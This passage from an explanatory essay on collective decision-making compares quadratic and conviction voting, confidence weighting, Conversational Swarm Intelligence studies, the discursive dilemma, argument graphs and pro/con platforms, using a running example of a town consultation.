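The first vote takes one credit, the second takes three more, and the third takes five more. If people keep buying votes until the next one isn't worth the credits, they end up with votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. Charging real money would favour the rich, so organisers usually give everyone the same number of credits.

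Suppose each resident gets 100 credits and uses them to cast votes in proportion to their ratings. Someone who rated the car-free street +1, night buses +2 and parking −1 would cast about four votes for the street, eight for the buses and four against parking. Across the town, night buses get 396 votes, the pavements 238, the car-free street 109 and parking −77. The car-free street and parking have swapped places compared with the ranking by mean rating, because people with mild opinions about everything still spend all their credits and so have as much influence as people with strong opinions. Equal budgets therefore show what each person cares about most, but not whether one person cares more than another.

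People now have a reason not to exaggerate, because putting all 100 credits into the car-free street means giving up eight votes for the buses. The method's weak point is collusion. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but two people who cast five each need only 50 between them, so it depends on preventing fake accounts and vote trading.

*Conviction voting* uses time as the cost. Online communities developed it for spending shared funds. Members commit tokens to a proposal, and the weight of those tokens builds up for as long as they stay there:

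weight today = *a* × weight yesterday + tokens committed

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.9 and daily updates, one token counts for 1 on the first day, 4.1 after five days and almost 10 after two months. In the usual version, a proposal passes when its weight reaches a threshold that rises with the amount of money it requests.

This rule rewards persistence, which is only loosely related to intensity. If 32 residents each commit a token to cheaper parking for 30 days, they build up a weight of 306, while 60 residents who each commit a token to night buses for five days build up only 246. The rule also reacts slowly when a reason fails. If the 36 people who relied on the safety argument withdrew their tokens from the buses, the weight they had built up would shrink by 10% a day, and nearly half of it would remain after a week.

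### When confidence deserves extra weight

Confidence matters when a question has a correct answer, such as whether late buses would make the journey home safer. Suppose each voter is right with a known probability *p*, voters make errors independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for "yes" then multiplies the odds of "yes" by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which gives the best weight for each vote:

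weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% voter can therefore outvote five 60% voters, but not six. A person who does no better than chance gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. But if the five 60% voters all read the same misleading article, their errors aren't independent, and together they may deserve little more weight than one of them.

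Organisers seldom know how accurate each person is, and a one-off consultation has no earlier questions from which to estimate it. Asking people how sure they are and using that instead gives a lot of power to the overconfident. A resident who claims to be 99% sure would count for more than eleven who say they are 60% sure.

Experiments show that stated confidence is useful under some conditions. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people judge faint visual patterns and talk whenever they disagreed. Pairs did better than their better member would have done alone when the two had similar ability, but worse when one was much less able than the other.

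In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat paired up people who had never met and always took the answer of the more confident one. This did better than the best individual on questions that most people got right, but worse on questions that most people got wrong, because the more confident person was more likely to hold the popular wrong answer. So confidence seems to follow the popular answer more than the correct one, and weighting answers by confidence makes a common mistake worse.

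The "surprisingly popular" method, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, tries to correct common mistakes. People give their own answer and estimate what share of others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg tend to expect most others to get it wrong, so Harrisburg turns out to be more popular than predicted.

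Suppose 60 residents believe late buses would make the journey home safer and expect 80% of the town to agree. The other 40 have waited at the stops at night and disagree, but expect 70% of the town to say "safer". On average, residents predict that 24% will say no. Since 40% do, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and the method picks it over the majority answer. In tests on 490 questions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It depends on the better-informed people knowing that others are less informed. It makes no sense for preferences, since a town shouldn't choose a proposal just because few people expected others to like it.

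### Reading conviction from a conversation

All of these rules ask participants for numbers or tokens. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence* (CSI) gets its numbers from what people write to each other. Unanimous AI developed the method, which it now also calls Hyperchat AI, and sells it as a platform called Thinkscape.

Conversations work best with about four to seven people. In a larger group, each person gets less time to speak and waits longer to reply. CSI therefore divides a large group into small rooms that talk at the same time. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent in each room picks out the main points of the discussion and passes them to agents in other rooms, which present them there as a participant would. A matching program chooses which points to send to each room. It favours points that the room has not yet discussed and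 that are likely to challenge its current view, because people reveal more about their convictions when they have to defend them. The agents are designed to add no opinions of their own, but they adjust their wording to convey how strongly people in the other rooms feel.

The process can start from an open question. In a 2026 guest post for VentureBeat, the company's founder, Louis Rosenberg, describes 110 people in 24 rooms who discussed which Super Bowl advert was the most effective. They suggested 54 adverts, and after ten minutes the software ranked them all by their support in the conversations. It also wrote a short explanation of why a Pepsi advert with polar bears won. The explanation mentions humour, nostalgia and the jab at Coca-Cola. This is fast and close to what the town wants. But with about two participants per advert, most people can't have discussed most of the list, and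 the explanation doesn't show how many people liked the advert for each reason.

### Eighty-one voters in fifteen rooms

Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, explain how CSI can turn conversation into a ranking. They put 81 Republican voters into 15 rooms for six minutes and asked which of six candidates in the party's presidential primary the American public would support most. After every five messages in a room, or at most 15 seconds after a new one, a language model (GPT-3.5) rated each person's preference for each candidate from −3 to +3, with 0 for any candidate the person hadn't mentioned. The candidate with the highest average won. The method averages ratings as a survey would, but a model infers them from the conversation instead of people entering them.

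Ron DeSantis won easily. His average stayed between 1.62 and 1.81 throughout, and no rival's rose above 0.31. The rivals' low scores are hard to interpret, because a voter who spent six minutes on DeSantis counts as neutral about Nikki Haley, whatever they thought of her. The discussion changed few minds. DeSantis was the top choice of about 60 people at the start and 55 at the end. The researchers interpret this as his support holding up under criticism, which is fair, but a show of hands would have found the same winner.

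The system recorded 410 reasons, 266 for candidates and 144 against. DeSantis had 206 in favour and 54 against, while second-placed Haley had 28 in favour. These are counts of statements, so someone who gives five reasons adds five. According to the language model's summary, 62 participants argued for DeSantis and 24 argued against him. If both figures are right, those 62 people gave 3.3 reasons each on average, and at least five people argued on both sides, since there were only 81 participants. That is possible in a debate, but the counts could also be wrong.

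The summary lists supporters' reasons as his name recognition, his handling of the pandemic, his donors and approval from Elon Musk, but it doesn't show how many of the 62 people gave each one. If the point about donors turned out to be false, readers couldn't tell whether he would lose one supporter or thirty. The researchers report that they checked the preference labels by hand and judged them highly accurate, but they give no figures, and that check did not cover the reasons.

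### Does the method make groups more accurate?

The company's researchers have tested Thinkscape on several tasks with a correct answer or a measurable score. Company staff wrote or co-wrote all of these studies, several with Carnegie Mellon University, so their choice of comparisons deserves close attention.

| Task | Thinkscape | Typical individual | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting gumballs, average error | 12% | 55% | 25% (mean of a survey) |
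| IQ puzzles, correct | 80.5% | 45.7% | 64.1% (simulated vote) |
| Fantasy football, points | 86.8 | 77.2 | 74.2 (most popular picks) |
| Baseball 2025, correct | 58% | | about 55% (bookmakers' odds) |
| Basketball 2025–26, correct | 62% | 52% | 50% (bookmakers); 54.8% (Polymarket) |

The gumball result is the least informative. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of one jar and had them choose among ten answers, once in a survey and once in 47 linked rooms. With only one jar, one estimate could have landed closer than another by chance. They also compared the rooms' estimate with the survey's mean rather than its median, which Galton used for guesses of an ox's weight and which a few wild guesses barely affect.

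In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave groups of about 35 people Raven's matrices, puzzles in which you work out the missing piece of a pattern. Each group talked in separate rooms, with AI agents passing points between them. To simulate a vote, the researchers drew answers from 35 people who had taken the test alone, found the most popular answer in each of six small groups, and then the most popular across those groups. The groups that talked scored 16 percentage points higher than this vote. That is a large lead, and it makes sense because someone who spots the pattern can explain it to the others. But the study didn't include separate rooms that talked without the AI agents, so we can't tell whether linking the rooms helped.

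Discussion groups can do very well without exchanging arguments with each other. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires answer factual questions alone, then discuss some of them in separate groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

The football study, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), has a better comparison because the same fans supplied both sets of answers. Each week for 11 weeks, 25 to 30 of them chose five players on a fixed budget, first alone and then together through Thinkscape. The group's choices matched the most popular individual picks for 40 of the 55 players, and in 13 of the other 15 cases the group's player scored more. However, the most popular picks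 are a weak baseline when five choices have to fit one budget, and they scored less than the median fan. The fans had also already thought about the problem alone before they discussed it.

### Talk, confidence and sports results

In a sports study where software measured conviction, groups were more accurate when they were more confident. Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, had groups of 20 to 25 fans predict baseball games. They called a prediction "high confidence" if the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs. Of these 27 predictions, 78% were right, compared with the 57% implied by the odds. Of the other 32, 41% were right, compared with an implied 53%. Overall, the groups got 34 of 59 games right, only slightly better than the odds implied.

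Groups that talked more made more accurate high-confidence predictions but less accurate low-confidence ones. With above-average talk, high-confidence predictions were 88% right and low-confidence predictions 31% right, compared with 64% and 47% when groups talked less. The researchers think the quieter low-confidence groups were probably facing toss-up games with no strong arguments either way, while groups that argued hard and still stayed unsure would naturally make the weakest predictions. But uncertainty would better explain accuracy near 50% than 31%, and these comparisons rest on 11 to 19 games each.

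The basketball study treats talk differently. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, asked groups of 25 to 30 fans to bet either 10 or 20 points on one of two teams, after allowing for the bookmakers' handicap. From the chat, a language model divided each person's support among the four options as shares *w* that add up to 100%. The system combined the shares for the whole group:

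forecast = −2 × *w*(A, 20 points) − *w*(A, 10 points) + *w*(B, 10 points) + 2 × *w*(B, 20 points)

A result below −0.08 counted as a prediction for team A, a result above 0.08 as a prediction for team B, and anything in between as a toss-up. A person's support score for a 20-point bet rose if they sounded certain and gave convincing reasons. The score therefore reflects persuasiveness and writing style as well as confidence.

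The groups got 31 of 50 games right, not counting six toss-ups. Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68% only after the researchers dropped the 12 games in which people had typed least. They compared that 68% with the 54.8% accuracy of Polymarket, an online prediction market, across the full set of games, and even then the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.062). Researchers who can choose a cut-off after the fact can usually find one that looks good, and in the baseball study they had divided games by the average number of messages, not by the lowest quarter of characters typed.

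Unanimous AI's *We’ve Been Busy* nevertheless describes the 62% against 55% as a statistically significant win over Polymarket. By a simple calculation, a group whose true accuracy was 54.8% would get at least 31 of 50 games right about one time in five. The fans also made their own predictions before each discussion. Comparing the groups with a majority vote of those predictions would have shown directly what the conversation added, but the study compares the groups only with the average individual, the bookmakers and Polymarket.

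Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, later tested a different kind of agent, one that searches the web and volunteers facts. Groups of four or five fans predicted baseball games, and the agent joined half of the groups. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it. The agent made no clear difference to predictions of total runs, perhaps because the fans were mostly guessing. Across both questions, groups without the agent were right 52.9% of the time, close to the 53.6% implied by the betting odds. This suggests that small-group discussion alone gives fans little advantage over bookmakers, but that new information can help a lot.

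The most relevant test for an open consultation is the brainstorming study in *Large-scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of 75 people looked for new uses for traffic cones and toilet plungers, once in 15 linked rooms and once in a single chat room. Of the 147 people who filled in the survey, 75% preferred the linked rooms, and more than 80% felt more heard there. The single chat room was an easy baseline to beat, since the company's own argument for CSI is that a chat room with dozens of people doesn't work. The study also measured only what people thought of the session, not the quality of their ideas.

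### Social influence

When people hear each other's views, their judgments are no longer independent, and the group's estimates can get worse. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions five times in a row. Some could see how others in their group of 12 had answered. These students' answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate on the whole, but the students became more confident in them. An organiser who took their agreement or confidence as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

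Influence can make a group's estimates more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that groups improved their average estimates when everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was connected to everyone, the group tended to move towards that person's view, whether or not it was right. In an Erasmus University thesis, Magoulas tested an earlier Unanimous AI product in which people moved sliders while watching everyone else's answers. This method produced smaller errors than a simple average of independent answers, although the company provided access to the product.

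Unanimous AI argues in *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg and colleagues) that its design limits the influence of loud people, managers and first speakers. A loud person or a manager can directly influence only their own room. An AI agent carries their ideas to other rooms, where they have to win support on merit. The first person to speak also has less influence, because 18 rooms produce 18 first ideas. There is some evidence that discussion is more balanced. In an earlier company study with groups of 48, the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37% smaller than in a single chat room.

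These replies deal with loud people better than with influence in general. A forceful speaker in a room of five still reaches everyone listening. The agents word their messages to show how strongly others feel, so they spread conviction as well as arguments, and the matching program decides which views each room hears. In the basketball study, participants also saw a live chart of support, first for their own room, then for a few rooms, and finally for the whole group. The company says this gradual widening limits social influence early on. By the end, though, people are discussing the running result while the software is still measuring what they think. Polis raises a similar issue by showing partial results.

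A game's result eventually shows whether the influence helped a sports forecast, but the town's question has no such result to check against. If residents end up agreeing about the car-free street, the town can't tell whether they found a good argument or just followed the chart. It could find out more by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion and hiding the chart from a random half of the rooms.

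### Whose reasons are they?

Unanimous AI (2026) says that Thinkscape identifies the most influential arguments for each outcome and the strongest arguments against it. In principle, the system records more than most consultations do, because it stores who said what, when, and how others reacted. An organiser could use these records to see who changed their minds after hearing a particular argument.

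None of these studies reports asking participants whether the reasons recorded under their names were right, or whether the argument the system had labelled influential had influenced them. The surveys asked instead whether people felt heard, preferred the platform, or found the AI agents useful. As with agreement on Polis, a person can repeat an argument that an agent introduced without holding their view because of it.

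This would be easy to test. After the six minutes, each of the 81 voters could have checked the label and reasons the model recorded for them and said which reason mattered most. Their answers would have replaced the model's estimate of 62 supporters with a count, and shown how many supporters would stay if a particular reason failed.

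## Ranking proposals through the arguments for and against them

Once the town knows which reasons its residents rely on, it could use those reasons to choose the winning proposals. But the reasons and the direct votes can lead to opposite results, as with the three experts on Arctic ice in the first section.

### When the reasons win and the proposal loses

Suppose someone suggests a tram, and all 100 residents agree that it is worth building if people would use it and the town can afford it, but not otherwise. They then answer three questions:

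| Residents | Would people use it? | Can the town afford it? | Is it worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 67 to 33 | Yes, 67 to 33 | No, 66 to 34 |

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in 1986, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named it the *discursive dilemma*.

A *premise-based* procedure takes the majority's view of each reason and derives the conclusion from those views, so the town builds the tram although 66 people think it shouldn't. A *conclusion-based* procedure counts only the votes on the tram. The town then rejects the tram but can't give a reason that most residents accept, since 67 think people would use it and 67 think it is affordable.

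The impossibility theorem from the first section, by Dietrich and List, applies whenever a set of answers to three or more questions is contradictory although no smaller part of it is. "People would use it, the town can afford it, and it isn't worth building" is such a set. The six conditions that no rule can then meet together are:

- It accepts any combination of ballots, as long as each ballot is consistent.
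- It always produces consistent group answers.
- It treats all participants equally.
- When the group is divided between just two complete sets of answers, it doesn't favour either set.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question.
- If someone switches to the group's own complete set of answers, the result stays the same.

Voting separately on each question meets every condition except consistency. The premise-based procedure instead drops the condition that each answer depends only on the votes on that question. Dietrich and List consider this one of the easier conditions to drop, and a verdict on the tram should arguably take into account what people think about its cost.

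*Distance-based* rules drop the same condition differently, by picking the consistent set of answers closest to everyone's ballots. If distance is the number of answers that differ, building the tram for both reasons differs from the 100 ballots on 132 answers in total. Rejecting it as unaffordable and rejecting it because nobody would use it each differ on 134, so the tram wins narrowly.

When the answers are quantities, Dietrich and List favour the median, but separate medians can be inconsistent too. In their example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median forecasts are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median forecast of total output is €2,900 billion. A premise-based procedure takes the first two medians and calculates total output from them.

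### Misreporting and accuracy

Consistency makes a rule easier to manipulate. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet the first four conditions and also prevent people from gaining by misreporting their views. The 33 residents who think people would use the tram but the town can't afford it want the town to reject it. Under the premise-based procedure, 18 of them could claim that nobody would use it. Only 49 residents would then say that people would use it, and the town would reject the tram. Under the distance-based rule, two of them could get the tram rejected by claiming that it would be neither used nor affordable. The closest result would then be to reject it because nobody would use it, with 132 differences against 134 for accepting it. Nobody can gain by lying in a yes-or-no vote on the tram alone.

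For forecasts, the median's resistance to exaggeration helps here too, since an expert can't pull it towards their own view by misreporting.

A premise-based procedure can be far more accurate than a direct vote when the reasons have correct answers. Suppose each resident is right about each reason 60% of the time, independently of the others. If the tram would be used and affordable, only about 36% of residents will get both reasons right, so a direct vote will almost certainly reject it. Separate majorities on the two reasons will both be right about 95% of the time. If the tram is unaffordable, a direct vote will nearly always reject it, and the premise-based procedure will do so about 98% of the time. The advantage shrinks as residents' judgment improves, since a direct vote also works once each resident is right more than about 71% of the time.

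The independence assumption is again the weak point. Dietrich and List allow for evidence that misleads everyone at once, and find that larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability never approaches certainty.

Of the ways to decide whether to build the tram, the premise-based procedure preserves reasons best. If an audit shows that the town can't afford the tram, the result changes automatically and everyone can see why. But the procedure can overrule most of the town, and the organiser has to decide which questions count as reasons. If the organiser started from "people would use it" and "it isn't worth building", both majority views, the town would have to conclude that the tram is unaffordable, although 67 people think the town can afford it.

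The procedure also needs everyone to agree on how the reasons lead to the conclusion. People may agree on this for a tram with two clear conditions, but few proposals in an open consultation are that clear-cut. Someone may want night buses for safety, think they cost too much, and still want them on balance.

### Scoring proposals by ranked reasons

Another approach is to ask people which considerations matter most and then score each proposal by the considerations it serves. In 2015, the political scientist Hannu Nurmi suggested two ways to do this for choosing between voting rules. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) sets out both methods formally.

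In Nurmi's second method, as they call it, each person ranks the criteria. With four criteria, the top one gets four points, the next three, and so on down to one. A proposal's score is the sum of everyone's points for the criteria it meets. Suppose everyone in X ranks clean air first, then access, trade and low cost, and everyone in Y ranks them in the opposite order. Air gets 60 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 280 points, access 260, trade 240 and cost 220.

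| Proposal | What it serves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Car-free street (C) | Air, trade | 520 |
| Night buses (N) | Access, trade | 500 |
| Pavements (R) | Access, cost | 480 |
| Cheaper parking (P) | Trade, cost | 460 |

The car-free street wins. But "access" covers both a safe way home and reaching late shifts, and the town should keep these separate. If everyone replaces access in their ranking with a safe way home followed by late shifts, the points become 340 for air, 360 for a safe way home, 260 for late shifts, 280 for trade and 260 for cost.

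| Proposal | Score with access as one reason | Score with access split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Night buses | 500 | 900 |
| Pavements | 480 | 880 |
| Car-free street | 520 | 620 |
| Cheaper parking | 460 | 540 |

Night buses now win easily, although nobody has changed their mind. Although duplicate proposals split support under some rules, duplicating a reason under this rule multiplies the proposal's support. Campaigners would therefore have a motive to submit their best argument in several wordings.

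Nurmi's other method goes down the group's ranking of criteria, keeping only the proposals that meet every criterion so far, and stops before a criterion would eliminate all the remaining proposals. With four reasons, it picks the car-free street, the only proposal that improves the air. After the split, a safe way home is the top criterion, and the method ends in a tie between night buses and the pavements. Suzuki and colleagues extend this method from picking winners to ranking all the options, and prove that their rule is the only one that meets five conditions they consider reasonable.

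Their model excludes the split in this example because it assumes that no two criteria are met by exactly the same options. But the problem would remain if the pavements offered a safe way home without helping people reach late shifts. The two reasons would then count as distinct criteria, and night buses would still win with 900 points, against 620 each for the pavements and the car-free street.

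A better solution is to have people rank a few broad headings and keep specific reasons underneath them. Access would then keep its 260 points, split, for example, into 130 for a safe way home and 130 for getting to late shifts. Night buses would still score 500. If the safety argument failed, they would lose 130 points and fall from second place to last. With access as a single reason, their score wouldn't change, because the buses would still take people to late shifts. The headings need to be fixed before anyone votes, since splitting a heading would have the same effect as splitting a reason.

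This method makes it easy to check what depends on a reason, because the organiser only has to change one entry in the table and add up the points again. But the people who fill in the table have a lot of power, and the residents' approvals don't count. Suzuki and colleagues use voting rules as their example, where a proof can settle whether a rule meets a given criterion, but whether night buses help the air is a matter of opinion. If officials decided that they do, the buses would rise from 500 points to 780.

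### Drawing the arguments as a graph

Unlike the premise-based procedure and the points method, argument graphs deal with arguments about other arguments, such as a reply to an objection. In the standard version, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second.

Take three arguments about night buses:

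- A: Run night buses, because they would make the way home safer.
- B: Most evening attacks happen at bus stops, so the buses wouldn't make it safer.
- C: Most evening attacks happen on the walk home, so they would.

Argument B attacks argument A, and B and C attack each other. A reader can accept an argument, reject it or stay undecided. A consistent reader accepts an argument exactly when they reject everything that attacks it, and rejects it exactly when they accept something that attacks it. That leaves three consistent positions: accept A and C and reject B; accept B and reject A and C; or stay undecided about all three.

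Dung describes the same thing in terms of sets. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack one another and together they attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. A and C form an acceptable set because C attacks B. B forms one by itself because it attacks C in return, but A doesn't because it has no attack on B.

If the group votes on each argument separately, the discursive dilemma comes back. In an argument graph, the tram could be a proposal that faces two objections, that nobody would use it and that the town can't afford it, each opposed by its denial. A majority rejects each objection, so the group should accept the tram, but a majority rejects the tram too. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) prove several impossibility results of this kind in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, but they also identify some shapes of graph for which voting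 argument by argument stays consistent.

Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi propose a more cautious family of rules, which never accept an argument that any participant rejects and never reject one that any participant accepts. The group is undecided about everything else. Every member can therefore defend the result without contradicting their own view.

### Which outcomes people accept

Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, tested whether ordinary people care about that advantage. They recruited 400 US residents online and gave each six short stories about a committee of ten. In one story, an expert says that a flu is a threatening pandemic, so the government should stock up on medicines. One argument against relying on the expert is that he has a financial interest in the companies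 that make the medicines, and the counterargument is that he has no such interest. Participants saw the committee's votes on these two arguments and said whether the committee should conclude that the government ought to stock up or declare itself undecided.

People followed the majority in 64% of the responses. They followed it less often when the conclusion would harm someone, for example by banning a football player (59% against 68%). They also followed it less often when the vote was six to four than when it was nine to one. Awad and colleagues report 58% and 64% for these votes, but their statistical table implies a gap of about 12 points, so the figure for nine to one was probably nearer 70%. People did not significantly prefer "undecided" in any of the 16 versions of the experiment.

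Telling participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision, or share the blame if it was wrong, made no detectable difference. This counts against the main argument for the cautious rules. The cautious rules would also be nearly useless in a consultation, because one dissenter among 100 residents is enough to leave an argument undecided.

The experiment doesn't settle the tram example, however. Participants saw votes on the arguments but no direct vote on the conclusion, so nobody had to overrule a majority that opposed it. They also judged only outcomes, without learning which rule had produced them.

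Voting on a graph shows what follows when an argument fails. If police figures prove B, then C and A both fail. But the graph doesn't record how many people relied on A. The 24 residents in Y who want the buses for late shifts wouldn't be affected, and the town would need a separate argument for them. Someone also has to decide where to draw the arrows between arguments.

### Graded scores from votes

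Labelling every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided is crude when thousands of people vote. Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, therefore combined Dung's graphs with votes, and Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, added votes on the arrows. Every argument gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of votes in favour) × (1 − *w*₁*s*₁) × (1 − *w*₂*s*₂) × …

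Each attacking argument has one bracket, where *s* is the attacker's score and *w* is the share of voters who think its attack makes sense. An argument without attackers keeps its share of the votes.

Eğilmez and colleagues show why the votes on arrows matter. In their example, "Governments should ban smoking" has 70 votes for and 70 against, so it starts at 0.50. Two relevant opposing arguments would lower it to about 0.39. Then someone posts "I like turtles" as an attack on it, and people vote 19 to 1 in favor of that claim. Without votes on arrows, this lowers the proposal's score to 0.02. Once people vote 36 to 4 that the attack makes no sense, the score rises to about 0.35.

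Like the points method, the formula is distorted by duplicates. An objection with a score of 0.4 and a fully accepted arrow lowers a proposal's score by 40%. If a reworded copy isn't caught, the two together lower it by 64%. The formula can also count an objection twice. Residents who know that attacks happen at bus stops may already have voted against the buses for that reason, and the formula then subtracts the objection again. The final score isn't a number of people, so the town couldn't use it to say how many residents support a proposal.

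In these graphs, whoever posts an arrow decides that it is an attack, and other people can only vote on its strength. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) leaves that judgment to each participant. Participants connect statements without marking the connections as for or against. Everyone then rates how desirable each statement is, from −1 to 1, and how far they believe each connection, from 0 to 1. A resident who likes historic buildings and one who doesn't care about them can agree that a sports centre would destroy some, and still draw different conclusions.

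From these ratings the model estimates what a person should think of a proposal:

estimate = sum of (belief in connection × rating of consequence) / sum of beliefs in connections

Suppose a resident rates a safer way home at 1 and believes with strength 0.8 that night buses would provide it. The resident also rates a higher council tax at −0.6 and believes with strength 0.4 that the buses would cause one. The estimated rating of the buses is (0.8 − 0.24)/1.2, or about 0.47. If the resident's direct rating of the buses is close to this, Ganzer and colleagues call the opinion coherent. They sensibly don't require coherence, since their example includes a retired man who dislikes the sports centre but likes most of what he expects it to bring. They prove that the combined opinion can be coherent even if the individual ones aren't.

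This comes close to the ideal of showing what would happen if a reason failed. Setting the belief in the safety connection to 0 changes the resident's estimate from 0.47 to −0.6, and the town can do this for everyone without asking them again. But this is only an estimate, and the resident might not change their mind that way. Averaging is also odd, because adding a small benefit to a large one lowers the score. The biggest drawback is the time it takes. With four proposals and five consequences for each, every resident would have to rate 24 statements and at least 20 connections.

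AI models could take over part of this work by judging which arguments attack each other. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank the arguments in 300 AI-written debates. When the models ranked the arguments directly, they agreed poorly, with an average correlation between rankings of about 0.3. In a second test, each model only scored how strongly every argument attacked every other, and a fixed formula turned these scores into a ranking. The formula lowers an argument's score for each attacker and raises it for each argument that attacks its attackers. This raised the average correlation to about 0.62. In a debate on police searches, the models placed one argument anywhere from 5th to 20th when they ranked directly, but the formula placed it first or second for all six.

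This is a clear improvement for outsiders who want to check a ranking, because anyone with the attack scores can rerun the formula. But the ranking can still be wrong. The scores had little relation to which arguments people find convincing, and the calculation doesn't include participants' votes. Misra and colleagues say the formula measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, so an argument that nobody answers does well.

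### Argument maps in use

People have built argument maps on public and research platforms for years. The Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks participants to label each contribution as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea. In an early trial in Naples, more than 200 students used it to discuss biofuels for three weeks and posted thousands of contributions. The trial showed that a large group can build a detailed map, but moderators had to check whether people had labeled their contributions correctly.

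Kialo, a public debate site that opened in 2017, arranges claims for and against a central thesis in a tree, and users rate how much impact each claim has on the one above it. Esin Durmus and colleagues found in 2019 that software could predict these ratings better when it was also given the claims further up the tree. The weight of a reason therefore depends partly on what it replies to, which is another argument for storing reasons with their proposals.

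Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues, in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, list the usual problems with formal maps. People struggle to learn the categories, to break a story into small pieces and to agree on where the pieces belong, and they often need trained facilitators. Their platform, ConsiderIt, uses only a list of pros and cons. Participants mark their position on a slider, write points or pick other people's, and then see how everyone else decided.

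"Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt" reports a trial on nine ballot measures before Washington State's 2010 election. 468 people took a position on at least one measure, and 147 of them wrote 344 points. Of the 678 pro/con lists that weren't empty, 41% had both a pro and a con. Among the positions where someone with a definite view had picked a point by another person with a definite view, 34% included a point from the opposing side. These results are encouraging for an election campaign, but the trial had no comparison group and its users leaned further left than the state's voters.

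ConsiderIt ranks the points by three measures with equal weight: how many people picked a point, what share of those who saw it picked it, and how evenly its appeal is spread across positions. For the last of these, *p* is one group's rate of picking the point, divided by the sum of all the groups' rates, and *n* is the number of groups:

evenness = −(sum over groups of *p* × logₙ *p*)

For the town's two groups, X and Y, a reason that 60% of each group picks scores the maximum of 1, and one that 90% of X and 20% of Y pick scores 0.68. A reason that only 5% of each group picks also scores 1, so the measure isn't enough on its own.

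In ConsiderIt, support for a measure comes from the slider, not from the reasons people choose. It may still preserve more information than an elaborate graph does, because it links each person's position to the reasons they chose. For the town, it could show how many supporters of night buses had picked the safety argument, and how many of those had picked only that argument. In Washington, however, 43% of positions included no reasons, partly because some users didn't notice they could add them.

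### When the map chooses the winner

In *Supporting Group Decisions by Mediating Deliberation to Improve Information Pooling*, Introne tested a map that did affect the decision. Twenty groups of five students typed arguments into a shared map to solve a fictional murder with three suspects. Some clues were known to only one member, and groups tend to neglect such clues in favour of what everyone already knows. For half of the groups, software combined the arguments and votes into a running score for each suspect, and the group could propose only the suspect with the highest score.

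Six of the ten groups with scoring chose the suspect best supported by the clues they had discussed, or one tied for best, compared with only one of the ten groups without scoring. Much of this gap was built in, because the software allowed no other choice. Six of the groups with scoring found the real culprit, compared with five of those without.

The problems the groups had are more useful to an organiser. One group changed its inputs at the end until the software's result matched the decision it had already made. In another, two people who disagreed tried to outvote each other and cast 81% of the votes. People also filed arguments on the wrong side in 4% of posts with scoring and 10% without. The software also seemed to disrupt a valuable phase in which most groups without scoring worked out a shared story of the crime. This phase nearly disappeared in the groups with scoring. A map that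 breaks a case into separate points may leave out how the points fit together.

### Networks with probabilities

Some reasons are more or less likely rather than simply right or wrong, and one piece of evidence can change how much another counts. A *Bayesian network* represents this as a graph in which arrows stand for influences and each point has a table of probabilities. When someone enters new evidence, the software updates the other probabilities.

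*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that helps small groups with no background in the subject build such a network. In one training problem, a swimmer fails a doping test. Before any evidence, the chance that a competitor has cheated is about 2%. For the swimmer, it rises to 32% after one positive sample and 96% after a second, then falls to 49% when the group learns that she took a permitted medicine that can cause a positive result. Of the methods in this section, this one shows most precisely how much a conclusion depends on one piece of evidence.

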